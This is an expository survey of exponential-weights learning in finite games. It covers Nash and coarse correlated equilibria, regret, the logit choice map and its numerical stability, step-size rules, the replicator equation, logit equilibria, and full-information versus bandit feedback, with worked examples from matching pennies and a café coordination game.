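# Exponential weights in finite games under full-information and bandit feedback

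## Finite games, equilibria and regret

Exponential weights, also called Hedge or multiplicative weights, is a rule for choosing repeatedly from a fixed list of actions without knowing in advance which will do best. The player keeps a running total of the payoff each action has given, or would have given, and draws the next action at random with a probability that grows exponentially in its total. Actions with high totals soon get most of the probability, but the others always keep some. The player doesn't need a model of the environment or any knowledge of other players' goals, and the environment often consists of other players using the same rule. *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games* (Heliou, Cohen and Mertikopoulos, 2017) gives the example of a commuter who picks a route each morning without knowing how many others are on the road, and who may not even think of the choice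 as a game.

People use exponential weights with different goals. The most modest is low regret, which means earning about as much as the best single action would have earned over the same rounds. A more ambitious goal is for the players' behaviour, averaged over all rounds, to settle at an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Some users need the strategies in the latest round (the last iterate) to be at an equilibrium, for instance because they plan to keep only those strategies. A run of play can meet one of these goals and completely fail another, as an example below shows after some definitions.

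### Games and payoff vectors

A finite game in normal form has $N$ players. Each has a finite list of actions, $K$ of them here, and all players choose at the same time. A payoff function $u_i$ gives player $i$ a number for every joint action, that is, for every combination of one action per player. A pure strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy $x_i$ is a probability distribution over the $K$ actions, so that $x_{ia}$ is the probability with which player $i$ plays action $a$. Write $x$ for everybody's strategies together and $x_{-i}$ for the strategies of everybody except $i$. Players draw their actions independently, so player $i$'s expected payoff is

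$$u_i(x) = \sum_{(a_1,\dots,a_N)} u_i(a_1,\dots,a_N)\; x_{1a_1}\cdots x_{Na_N}.$$

Most of what follows uses a more convenient object, the payoff vector. It lists what player $i$ would get in expectation from each action while the others keep their strategies:

$$v_i(x) = \big(u_i(a; x_{-i})\big)_{a=1,\dots,K}, \qquad u_i(x) = \sum_a x_{ia}\, v_{ia}(x).$$

The vector $v_i(x)$ does not depend on player $i$'s own strategy. It contains everything about the other players that matters for player $i$'s choice in that round. Exponential weights adds up these vectors across rounds, or estimates of them when a player sees only part of each vector.

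Payoffs lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise. This assumption loses little generality. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) extend their regret bounds to payoffs between $a$ and $b$ by shifting and rescaling, which multiplies the bounds by $b-a$.

### Two small games and their equilibria

Two games serve as test cases throughout. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. Player 1, who picks the row, wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

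| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs here run from −1 to 1, so a regret bound for payoffs in $[0,1]$ doubles when applied to this table.

The other test case is a coordination game. Two friends want to meet at one of two cafés. Both prefer café A, and neither gains anything from sitting alone.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
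| B | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault (2024, *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms*) call a game a strong coordination game if payoffs are positive when all players choose the same action and 0 otherwise.

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile $x^*$ from which no player can gain by deviating alone, that is, $u_i(x^*) \ge u_i(x_i; x^*_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and every strategy $x_i$. An equivalent condition, easier to use in calculations, is that every action a player uses with positive probability attains the highest entry of that player's payoff vector. Otherwise the player could gain by moving probability from a worse action to a better one.

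In matching pennies, if player 2 shows Heads with probability $q$, player 1's payoff vector is $(2q-1,\; 1-2q)$. If $q$ is above one half, player 1 should always show Heads, so player 2 should always show Tails. That makes $q$ zero, a contradiction. The same argument rules out $q$ below one half, and it also applies to player 1's probability of showing Heads. In the only equilibrium, both players show each side half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.

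In the coordination game, if the other friend goes to A with probability $q$, the payoff vector is $(q,\; 0.6(1-q))$. Both going to A and both going to B are equilibria. A friend who mixes must be indifferent, which requires $q = 0.6(1-q)$, so $q = 0.375$. In the third equilibrium, each friend goes to A with probability 0.375 and to B with probability 0.625, and earns 0.375, well below the 0.6 they would get by always meeting at the worse café. The better café gets the smaller probability because each friend's mixture has to keep the other indifferent, and meeting at A is worth more, so a smaller chance of it is enough to match B. A friend who expects the other at A with probability above 0.375 should go to A, and one who expects a lower probability should go to B.

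An equilibrium is strict when every player has exactly one best reply, so any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. Both pure equilibria of the coordination game are strict. If both friends choose A and one switches, that friend's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mixed equilibria are never strict, because all the actions a player mixes over give the same expected payoff. A pure equilibrium can also fail to be strict, but only if some payoffs are exactly equal. In one example of D'Andrea and colleagues, player 1 always gets 1, and player 2 gets 1 for choosing the column that matches player 1's row. Each matching pair is an equilibrium but not a strict one, because player 1 loses nothing by switching rows.

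A learning rule run for finitely many rounds rarely reaches an exact equilibrium, so we also need an approximate notion. A $\delta$-equilibrium is a profile at which no player can gain more than $\delta$ by deviating alone. If player 1 shows Heads with probability 0.55 and player 2 shows Heads with probability 0.5, player 2 can gain 0.1 by always showing Tails and player 1 can gain nothing by deviating, so the pair is a 0.1-equilibrium.

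### Opposed and shared interests

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every cell. In such games, von Neumann's min-max theorem guarantees each player a mixed strategy that secures an expected payoff, the value of the game to that player, whatever the opponent does. Neither player can secure more. The value of matching pennies is 0. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, write rock, paper, scissors as a table of losses between 0 and 1, with a loss of one half for a tie. The two players' losses then sum to 1 instead of 0, which doesn't change the equilibria because they depend only on payoff differences.

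For two-player zero-sum games the exploitability gap measures the distance from equilibrium in a single number. It is the total that the two players could gain by each switching to a best reply against the other's current strategy. The current payoffs cancel in the sum, which leaves

$$\text{gap}(x) = \max_a v_{1a}(x) + \max_b v_{2b}(x).$$

In matching pennies, with Heads probabilities $p$ and $q$, the gap is $|2p-1| + |2q-1|$. If player 1 shows Heads 70% of the time and player 2 half the time, the gap is 0.4, and player 2 could gain all of it by changing strategy. The gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium, and a gap of $g$ implies that the pair of strategies is a $g$-equilibrium.

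Potential games are the opposite case. A game is a potential game if a single function $\phi$ of the joint action records every player's gain from every deviation:

$$u_i(b; a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i; a_{-i}) = \phi(b; a_{-i}) - \phi(a_i; a_{-i})$$

for every player $i$, every joint action and every alternative action $b$. Congestion games, in which drivers slow each other down on shared roads, are the standard application. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, describe potential games as those with aligned incentives and contrast them with games like matching pennies, whose incentives are anti-aligned.

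The coordination game is a potential game for the simplest possible reason. The friends have the same payoff in every cell, so that common payoff can serve as $\phi$, with the value 1 at (A, A), 0.6 at (B, B) and 0 elsewhere. When one friend moves from B to A while the other is at A, that friend's payoff rises by 1 and so does $\phi$, and the other deviations check out in the same way. Extended to mixed strategies in which the friends choose A with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the potential is

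$$\phi(p,q) = pq + 0.6(1-p)(1-q).$$

The potential's two local maxima are the two pure equilibria, and the mixed equilibrium is a saddle point. At the mixed equilibrium, each friend plays A with probability 0.375. If both raise this probability by 0.1, the potential rises by 0.016; if one raises it by 0.1 and the other lowers it by 0.1, the potential falls by 0.016. A process that climbs the potential would therefore tend to leave the mixed equilibrium after even a tiny shift by both friends in the same direction.

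Matching pennies has no potential function. Suppose play starts at (Heads, Heads) and the loser of each round switches sides. Player 2 switches first, the players then alternate, and each switch raises the switching player's payoff by 2. After four switches they are back at (Heads, Heads), so a potential would have to rise by 8 and also return to its starting value, which is impossible.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

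Players who learn from a common history end up with actions that depend on each other, even though each draws independently within a round. Describing such a record takes a distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions, which need not be a product of separate mixed strategies. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by committing beforehand to one fixed action while the others go on following $\sigma$:

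$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\,[u_i(a)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\,[u_i(b; a_{-i})] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } b.$$

Suppose the friends flip a public coin to decide whether both go to A or both go to B. Each earns 0.8 on average. A friend who committed to A while the other followed the coin would earn 0.5, and one who committed to B would earn 0.3. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, although no pair of independent strategies could produce it. The set of coarse correlated equilibria is also called the Hannan set. It always contains the Nash equilibria, and *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) notes that in some games the Nash equilibria are only a small part of it.

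The definition restricts play more in some games than in others. In the coordination game the coin can have any bias, so there is a continuum of these equilibria, and the definition guarantees a friend only 0.375, the least that the better of the two commitments can earn whatever the other friend does. Matching pennies has only one such equilibrium. Each player can get at least 0 by committing to the better side, and the payoffs sum to zero, so both must earn exactly 0 and neither can favour a side. The only distribution that meets these conditions puts probability one quarter on each cell, which is the Nash equilibrium.

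### Regret

External regret, or simply regret, compares a player's earnings with those of the best fixed action in hindsight. If $a(t)$ is the joint action in round $t$, player $i$'s regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Reg}_i(T) = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(b; a_{-i}(t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a(t)).$$

Suppose player 2 shows Heads in seven of ten rounds of matching pennies and player 1 wins four rounds. Player 1 earns −2 but would have earned 4 by always showing Heads, so the regret is 6. When players observe full mixed strategies, regret is defined the same way, with expected payoffs instead of realised ones. Regret can also be negative. Two friends who meet five times at A and five times at B earn 8 each. Either would have earned 5 by always going to A while the other's choices stayed the same, so each has a regret of −3.

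A player with foresight could win every round of matching pennies, but no rule can guarantee a payoff close to that against every opponent. The benchmark is therefore a weaker one, the payoff of the best fixed action. Auer and colleagues define regret against any sequence of actions and observe that a player cannot keep it small for all sequences at once. Their general bound grows with the hardness of the sequence, roughly the number of times it switches from one action to another. They treat the best fixed action, which involves no switching, as a special case because it connects their results to game theory. The player must randomize to guarantee small regret even against this benchmark. An opponent who can predict a deterministic player wins every round, so over $T$ rounds the player earns $-T$, while the better of the two fixed sides would have earned at least 0, which makes the regret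 at least $T$.

A more serious objection is that the comparison holds the others' actions fixed, while in a game the others react. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995), in *Gambling in a rigged casino*, concede that the definition becomes a bit strange against an opponent who reacts, because a player who had stuck to one action would have faced different payoffs from those recorded. Low regret therefore does not guarantee that a player did as well as possible in the repeated game. Two friends stuck at café B have no regret, though one of them might have drawn the other to A by waiting there for a few days.

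The players' regrets measure how far their play is from a coarse correlated equilibrium. Let $\sigma$ be the empirical distribution of play, which puts weight $1/T$ on the joint action of each round. Player $i$'s regret divided by $T$ is then what player $i$ would gain in expectation under $\sigma$ by committing to the best fixed action.

Players can have zero regret and average strategies at equilibrium while their actual play never approaches equilibrium. Suppose two players of matching pennies repeatedly cycle through the pure strategies (Heads, Heads), (Heads, Tails), (Tails, Tails) and (Tails, Heads). Over four rounds, each player wins twice and loses twice, and would have done equally well by always playing Heads or always playing Tails, so both have zero regret at the end of each cycle. Each plays Heads half the time, so their average strategies are exactly the equilibrium. Yet the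 exploitability gap is 2 in every round, the largest possible value. Heliou and colleagues study the actual sequence of play because a player could swing between poor strategies forever while the averages converge.

### Where the rule came from

The benchmark predates exponential weights. According to *Conditional Universal Consistency*, Blackwell in 1956 and Hannan in 1957 designed the first learning rules that meet it. Kalai and Vempala's *Efficient Algorithms for Online Decision Problems* describes Hannan's idea as picking whatever has worked best so far, with some randomness added, which is a related but different rule from exponential weights. The multiplicative form came out of research on combining predictions. Littlestone and Warmuth's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1992), which had circulated in earlier versions since 1989 and appeared in a journal in 1994, lets a pool of predictors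 vote and multiplies the weight of those that err by a fixed factor below 1. Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) extended the construction to general decisions and losses. Freund and Schapire then named the rule Hedge, proved its guarantee for arbitrary bounded losses and applied it to repeated matrix games. Their *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) used it to give a new proof of the min-max theorem. In this work, the player learns the payoff of every action, including those not chosen. With Auer and Cesa-Bianchi, they had meanwhile studied the bandit case, in which the player sees only the payoff of the chosen action. The 1995 version of their algorithm, Exp3, had a regret per round that shrank like $T^{-1/3}$. By 2002 they had improved this to $T^{-1/2}$ and proved that no algorithm can achieve a faster rate against arbitrary payoffs.

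## From scores to a mixed strategy with the logit choice map

Exponential weights repeats the same two steps in every round. Player $i$ converts its vector of scores $Y_i$, one score per action, into a mixed strategy and draws an action from it. After play the player gets a payoff signal $\hat v_i(t)$, a vector that also has one entry per action, and adds it to the scores:

$$x_i(t) = \Lambda_i(Y_i(t)), \qquad Y_i(t+1) = Y_i(t) + \gamma\,\hat v_i(t).$$

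The number $\gamma>0$ is the step size, and $\Lambda_i$ is the logit choice map, which many programmers know as softmax:

$$\Lambda_{ia}(y) = \frac{e^{y_a}}{\sum_b e^{y_b}}.$$

*Accelerated Regularized Learning in Finite N-Person Games* (Lotidis, Giannou et al., 2024) treats the signal as a black box. Under full-information feedback, the signal is the payoff vector $v_i(x(t))$, and a player who sees less has to estimate that vector. The examples below use full information.

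The scores $(1,2,3)$ have exponentials of about 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, which add up to 30.19, so the strategy is about $(0.09, 0.24, 0.67)$. Each extra point of score multiplies an action's weight by $e \approx 2.72$.

In the coordination game, suppose both friends start with scores of zero and use $\gamma = 1$. Equal scores give equal probabilities, so in round 1 each goes to café A with probability 0.5 and has the payoff vector $(0.5, 0.3)$. These payoffs become the new scores, and the probability of A in round 2 is $1/(1+e^{-0.2}) \approx 0.55$. The payoff vector in round 2 is about $(0.55, 0.27)$, which brings the scores to $(1.05, 0.57)$ and the probability of A in round 3 to 0.62. In round 4 it is 0.70. The increases get larger because each friend's shift towards A raises the other's expected payoff from A.

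### Deriving the map from an entropy bonus

Many functions would give higher probabilities to higher scores. The exponential one is the solution to a simple optimisation problem. A player who only wanted to maximise the expected score $\sum_a x_a y_a$ would put all probability on the leading action and would jump to another whenever the lead changed hands. To soften this, add a bonus for spreading probability around, the entropy $-\sum_a x_a \log x_a$. The entropy is 0 for a pure strategy and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ actions are equally likely. The player then solves

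$$\max_x \; \sum_a x_a y_a - \sum_a x_a \log x_a \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_a = 1.$$

With a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint, the derivative with respect to $x_a$ must vanish:

$$y_a - \log x_a - 1 - \mu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_a = e^{y_a - 1 - \mu}.$$

The factor $e^{-1-\mu}$ is the same for every action, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so it equals $1/\sum_b e^{y_b}$. This gives the logit map, $x_a = e^{y_a}/\sum_b e^{y_b}$. The constraint $x_a \ge 0$ never binds, because the slope of $-x\log x$ becomes infinite as $x$ approaches zero, so the solution gives every action positive probability. The solution is unique because the objective is strictly concave.

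For the scores $(1,2,3)$, the logit strategy has an expected score of 2.58 and an entropy of 0.83, a total of 3.41. Always playing the third action gives a total of 3, with no entropy, and mixing evenly gives $2 + \log 3 \approx 3.10$. The maximum of expected score plus entropy is always $\log\sum_b e^{y_b}$. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, note that this maximum lies between the highest score and the highest score plus $\log K$, and show that its gradient is the logit map.

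Other penalties for concentrating probability lead to other maps. In general, a player chooses

$$Q(y) = \arg\max_x \Big\{ \sum_a x_a y_a - h(x) \Big\},$$

where $h$ is a strongly convex function, the regulariser. Learning rules of this form go by the name "follow the regularised leader", and exponential weights is the case in which $h$ is the negative entropy $\sum_a x_a \log x_a$.

Random noise can replace the entropy bonus. If a player adds independent noise from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) to each score and picks the action with the highest total, the player chooses each action with exactly its logit probability. Such noise links exponential weights to Hannan's older rule. According to *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013), Hofbauer and Sandholm showed that any noise with a smooth, strictly positive density gives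 the same choice probabilities as some penalty function. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) traces the logit map to McFadden's work on discrete choice, the statistical study of how people pick among a few options.

### Properties of the logit map

Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because the constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Only differences matter, and they matter in a simple way:

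$$\log\frac{x_a}{x_b} = y_a - y_b.$$

The log-odds of two actions equal the difference of their scores, whatever the other actions' scores are. If a player sees all payoffs and action $a$ earns at least $d$ less than action $b$ in every round, the odds of $a$ against $b$ shrink by a factor of at least $e^{\gamma d}$ per round, so the probability of $a$ decays exponentially. It never reaches zero, because an exponential is always positive. An action that has done badly for a long time can therefore become likely again, but only after it has made up the whole deficit in its score.

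The Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, describes how the strategy responds to small changes in the scores:

$$\frac{\partial x_a}{\partial y_b} = x_a\big(\mathbb{1}[a=b] - x_b\big).$$

Raising an action's score increases its probability and lowers the other actions' probabilities in proportion to their current values. At the scores $(1,2,3)$, raising the third score by 0.1 increases the third probability by about 0.022 and lowers the second by about 0.016 and the first by about 0.006. If an action's probability is close to 0 or 1, a small change in its score barely changes that probability.

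These derivatives limit how fast a strategy can change. Gao and Pavel bounded the distance between two strategies by the distance between their score vectors. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, halved that bound and proved that no smaller constant works. If no score changes by more than $c$, no probability changes by more than $c/2$. When every entry of the signal lies between 0 and 1, subtracting one half from each entry leaves the strategy unchanged and limits each score's change to $\gamma/2$, so no probability can change by more than $\gamma/4$ in a round. The $\gamma/4$ bound doesn't cover estimates built from bandit feedback, which can be much larger than 1.

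### The step size as an inverse temperature

With a constant step $\gamma$ and scores that start at zero, the strategy is the logit map of $\gamma$ times the total payoffs. It also maximises total expected payoff plus $1/\gamma$ times the entropy of the strategy. Physicists call $\gamma$ an inverse temperature. If the total payoffs are $(1,2,3)$, a step of 0.1 gives $(0.30, 0.33, 0.37)$, close to an even mixture, and a step of 10 puts probability above 0.9999 on the third action. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the strategy approaches follow-the-leader, which plays the action with the highest total payoff and splits evenly between tied actions.

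A small step doesn't keep play random forever, so the analogy can mislead. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, point out that scores grow with time, so the step mainly sets the speed of learning. If one of two actions is better by 0.1 in every round and $\gamma = 0.1$, the log-odds of the better action grow by 0.01 per round, and its probability passes 99% after about 460 rounds. With a step ten times larger, it takes about 46 rounds. The right step size depends on the regret a player can tolerate and on the feedback.

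### Keeping the exponentials within range

Scores that keep growing eventually become too large for a computer to exponentiate without overflow. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) gives the limits as about 11 in half precision, 88.7 in single precision and 710 in double precision. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and an action that always earns 1, single precision fails after fewer than 900 rounds. Large negative scores, which arise when a program works with losses, can also cause failure. If all the exponentials round to zero, the formula divides zero by zero.

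The usual remedy is to subtract the largest score from all of them first:

$$x_a = \frac{e^{y_a - \max_c y_c}}{\sum_b e^{y_b - \max_c y_c}}.$$

Subtracting the largest score leaves the strategy unchanged, because only differences matter, and makes every exponential at most 1 and the largest exactly 1. Some exponentials may still round to zero, but those terms are negligible in the sum. Blanchard and his co-authors found the shifted formula about as accurate as the original. They advise against the popular alternative of subtracting the logarithm of the whole sum inside the exponential, which avoids the division but tends to produce larger errors. A program should also store the scores rather than the weights $e^{y_a}$, which would overflow or vanish in the same way.

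In double precision, an action whose exponent is more than about 745 below the largest gets a computed probability of exactly zero, although its true probability is positive. The player will then never draw it unless something else, such as an exploration factor, gives it a positive probability.

### Two rules for a changing step size

Players who don't know in advance how many rounds they will play often use a step that shrinks over time, for example $\gamma_t = 1/\sqrt t$. They can apply it in two ways:

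$$Y_i(t+1) = \sum_{s\le t} \gamma_s \hat v_i(s) \qquad\text{or}\qquad Y_i(t+1) = \gamma_t \sum_{s\le t} \hat v_i(s).$$

The formula on the left gives each payoff a fixed weight when it arrives, while the formula on the right adds up the raw payoffs and rescales the whole sum every round. The left-hand rule is online mirror descent, and the right-hand rule is dual averaging. They are identical when the step is constant, but with $\gamma_t = 1/\sqrt t$ they differ from the second payoff on. If action A earns 1 in round 1 and action B earns 1 in round 2, rescaling gives them equal probability, while weighting on arrival gives A a probability of 0.57 because its payoff came first.

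This small bias can cause large regret. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds A earns 1 in each of the first 2,500 and nothing afterwards, while B earns 1 only in each of the remaining 7,500. Weighting on arrival gives A a score of almost 100. B's later payoffs count for so little that B doesn't catch up until about round 9,850, and the player's regret is about 4,800. With rescaling, B catches up in round 5,000, when its total payoff does, and the regret is below 10. *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging* (Fang, Harvey and colleagues, 2020) discusses a related theorem of Orabona and Pál, which shows that with steps of $1/\sqrt t$, weighting on arrival can have regret proportional to the number of rounds $T$, while rescaling always keeps it to the order of $\sqrt T$. The paper also shows that weighting on arrival recovers the same guarantee if a little of the starting point is mixed back in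 every round.

Weighting on arrival is still common in work on games. *The convergence rate of regularized learning in games*, by Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, uses it to study play that starts near an equilibrium and stays there, where early payoffs already point in the right direction. Anyone copying a step-size schedule from a paper should check which of the two formulas it was meant for.

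### The Euclidean projection map

Replacing the negative entropy with the quadratic penalty $h(x) = \tfrac12\sum_a x_a^2$ gives a different choice map. The solution is now the mixed strategy closest to the score vector in ordinary distance. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm give it in the form

$$\Pi_a(y) = \max\{y_a + \mu,\, 0\},$$

where the number $\mu$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the scores $(0, 0.5, 1)$ the right value is $\mu = -0.25$, and the strategy is $(0, 0.25, 0.75)$. The logit map gives $(0.19, 0.31, 0.51)$. The slope of the quadratic penalty stays finite at zero, so nothing prevents the player from dropping an action altogether.

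If the two friends use projection with $\gamma = 1$, they go to A with probability 0.6 in round 2, 0.78 in round 3 and 1 in round 4, when exponential weights has only reached 0.70. Near a strict equilibrium, projection reaches the equilibrium in finitely many rounds, whereas exponential weights only approaches it. Under bandit feedback, however, an action with probability zero produces no more observations, and the standard estimate of its payoff divides by zero. Giannou and colleagues avoid this by mixing in some exploration. Projection also has much weaker regret guarantees than exponential weights.

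Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe a family of penalties, based on the Tsallis entropy and indexed by a parameter $q$, that gives the negative entropy at $q=1$ and the quadratic penalty, up to a constant, at $q=2$.

### The replicator equation as the limit of small steps

The scores can be eliminated from the recursion altogether. Since adding $\gamma\hat v_{ia}$ to a score multiplies the weight by $e^{\gamma \hat v_{ia}}$, the new strategy follows directly from the old one:

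$$x_{ia}(t+1) = \frac{x_{ia}(t)\, e^{\gamma \hat v_{ia}(t)}}{\sum_b x_{ib}(t)\, e^{\gamma \hat v_{ib}(t)}}.$$

This is where the name multiplicative weights comes from. For small $\gamma$, $e^{\gamma v}$ is approximately $1 + \gamma v$. With full information the numerator is then about $x_{ia}(1+\gamma v_{ia}(x))$ and the denominator about $1 + \gamma u_i(x)$, since $\sum_b x_{ib}v_{ib}(x)$ is the player's expected payoff. Hence

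$$x_{ia}(t+1) - x_{ia}(t) \approx \gamma\, x_{ia}\big(v_{ia}(x) - u_i(x)\big).$$

Let each round last $\gamma$ units of time, divide by $\gamma$ and let $\gamma$ shrink to zero. The result is the replicator equation,

$$\dot x_{ia} = x_{ia}\big(v_{ia}(x) - u_i(x)\big).$$

Taylor and Jonker introduced the replicator equation above as a model of evolution, in which a type's share of the population grows when that type does better than average. A shorter derivation uses the Jacobian of the logit map. In continuous time the scores change at the rate $v_i(x)$, and multiplying this vector by the Jacobian gives the right-hand side of the equation.

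In the coordination game, where the friends choose A with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the equation for the first friend is $\dot p = p(1-p)(1.6q - 0.6)$. At $p=q=0.5$ this is 0.05, almost exactly the change in $p$ in the first round of the worked example, even though the step size of 1 is not small. Over many rounds the approximation errors can add up, and in some games they change the long-run behaviour.

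The equation has more rest points than the game has equilibria. If one friend always goes to A and the other always to B, their probabilities don't change, because the equation cannot raise a probability that is exactly zero. Exponential weights never starts at such a point, since finite scores give every action a positive probability. It also can't converge to a rest point that isn't an equilibrium. Suppose that play with a constant step and full information converges to some profile. If an action earns less there than another one, the gap between their scores grows without bound, and the action's probability goes to zero. Only best replies keep positive probability, so the limit is a Nash equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove the corresponding result in continuous time for their whole class of regularisers. These results don't guarantee that play converges.

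### Logit equilibria come from a different rule

The same logit map appears in another model of behaviour, and the two are easy to confuse. In the other model players don't add up past payoffs. They apply the map to their current payoff vectors, multiplied by a fixed number $\beta$, and the strategies are in equilibrium when they reproduce themselves:

$$x_i = \Lambda_i\big(\beta\, v_i(x)\big) \quad\text{for every player } i.$$

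McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the general idea and fitted it to data from experiments with people. A solution with the logit map is called a logit equilibrium, or logit quantal response equilibrium, and is usually not a Nash equilibrium. In the coordination game with $\beta=1$, each friend goes to A with probability 0.58. A friend who always went to A would gain 0.14 in expected payoff, but players in this model don't fully exploit such gains. In round 2, exponential weights with $\gamma=1$ chooses A with probability 0.55, the same as one application of this map to an even mixture. Its scores keep accumulating, so the probability passes 0.58 in round 3 and converges to 1.

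*An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games* (2011) describes rest points of this kind as the Nash equilibria of a modified game, in which each player also receives an entropy bonus of size $1/\beta$. This bonus stays the same size, whereas in exponential weights the accumulated payoffs eventually outweigh it. If a player uses all actions in a Nash equilibrium of the original game, those actions have equal payoffs, and the logit map turns equal payoffs into equal probabilities. A rest point can therefore be a Nash equilibrium of the original game only if every player mixes evenly over all actions, as in matching pennies.

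A small $\beta$ makes the logit equilibrium unique. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) proves that the equilibrium is unique, and that play converges to it when players apply the map repeatedly, for $\beta$ up to at least twice the previous limit. In the coordination game, the new condition is $\beta < 2.5$, while the older one was $\beta < 1$. At $\beta = 10$ the game has three logit equilibria, in which A has probability of about 0.003, 0.33 and 0.99995, each near one of the game's Nash equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as $\beta$ grows, though some Nash equilibria may not be approached.

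In two-player zero-sum games the logit equilibrium is unique for every $\beta$. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) contains a short proof. If $x$ and $z$ are both logit equilibria, taking logarithms and summing over players gives

$$\frac1\beta\sum_i\sum_a (x_{ia}-z_{ia})(\log x_{ia} - \log z_{ia}) = \sum_i\sum_a (x_{ia}-z_{ia})\big(v_{ia}(x) - v_{ia}(z)\big).$$

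The right-hand side is zero because the players' payoffs cancel. Each term on the left is positive unless $x_{ia} = z_{ia}$, so the two equilibria must be the same.

One model turns into the other if players discount old scores by a factor $1-\delta$ in each round, so that $Y_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)Y_i(t) + \gamma v_i(x(t))$. If the scores stop changing, then $\delta Y_i = \gamma v_i(x)$, and the strategies form a logit equilibrium with $\beta = \gamma/\delta$. The scores stay bounded, so no action's probability can go to zero. Gao and Pavel studied a continuous-time version and proved convergence to logit equilibria for a class of games that includes rock, paper, scissors. In the coordination game with $\gamma = \delta = 0.1$, each friend's probability of choosing café A settles at 0.58. Without discounting, it approaches 1 with the same step size.

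## What the players observe and how to estimate the rest

The score update accepts any signal with one entry per action, but most players never see the payoffs of all their actions in a round. A commuter knows how long today's route took and can only guess how long the others would have taken. How accurately the signal can match the payoff vector $v_i(x)$ depends on what the player observes after each round.

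### Three signals for the same payoff vector

We write $\alpha = (\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N)$ for the joint action the players draw in a round, and keep $a$ for any single action.

Under full-information feedback, player $i$ sees $v_i(x)$, the expected payoff of each action against the other players' mixed strategies. For this, the other players must disclose their probabilities, or one program must run all the players, as in self-play. Lotidis and colleagues call this model the least realistic of the three and use it as a benchmark.

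Under pure-payoff feedback, the player sees what each action would have earned against the actions the others drew:

$$v_i(\alpha) = \big(u_i(a;\alpha_{-i})\big)_{a=1,\dots,K}.$$

*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) gives the example of a driver who checks a navigation app to see how long another route would have taken. It contrasts this with auctions and online advertising, where it is unclear how a bidder could work out what a different bid would have earned. Such a bidder has only bandit feedback, the single number $u_i(\alpha)$.

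In the coordination game, suppose both friends go to café A with probability 0.5. The first friend's payoff vector is then $(0.5, 0.3)$, which the first friend observes under full-information feedback. In the other two models, the signal depends on which café each friend actually goes to. The last column gives an estimate that the first friend can compute from the payoff received, using the formula derived below.

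| First friend | Second friend | Pure payoffs | Payoff received | Estimate from that payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | (1, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) |
| A | B | (0, 0.6) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| B | A | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| B | B | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | (0, 1.2) |

Each row has probability one quarter. The pure payoffs average to $(0.5, 0.3)$, and so do the estimates.

For pure payoffs this holds in every game. The others draw their actions independently from $x_{-i}$, so

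$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(a;\alpha_{-i})\big] = \sum_{\alpha_{-i}} \Big(\prod_{j\ne i} x_{j\alpha_j}\Big)\, u_i(a;\alpha_{-i}) = u_i(a;x_{-i}) = v_{ia}(x).$$

The pure payoff vector therefore equals the mixed one plus noise with mean zero. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the noise in each entry has absolute value at most 1 and variance at most 1/4. These bounds do not depend on player $i$'s own strategy, so they are the same for an action the player almost never chooses as for the one it chooses most often.

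An unbiased signal does not make the next strategy unbiased, because the logit map is not linear. With a step size of 1, full information raises the probability of A to 0.55 in round 2. Pure payoffs raise it to 0.73 or lower it to 0.35, for an average of 0.54. Smaller steps reduce this discrepancy.

### The same model under several names

Papers use different names for pure-payoff feedback. Giannou and colleagues call it "oracle-based", Lotidis and colleagues call it "realization-based", and Heliou and colleagues call it "semi-bandit". Heliou and colleagues also allow mean-zero random errors in the observed payoffs, as when a navigation app reports imprecise travel times.

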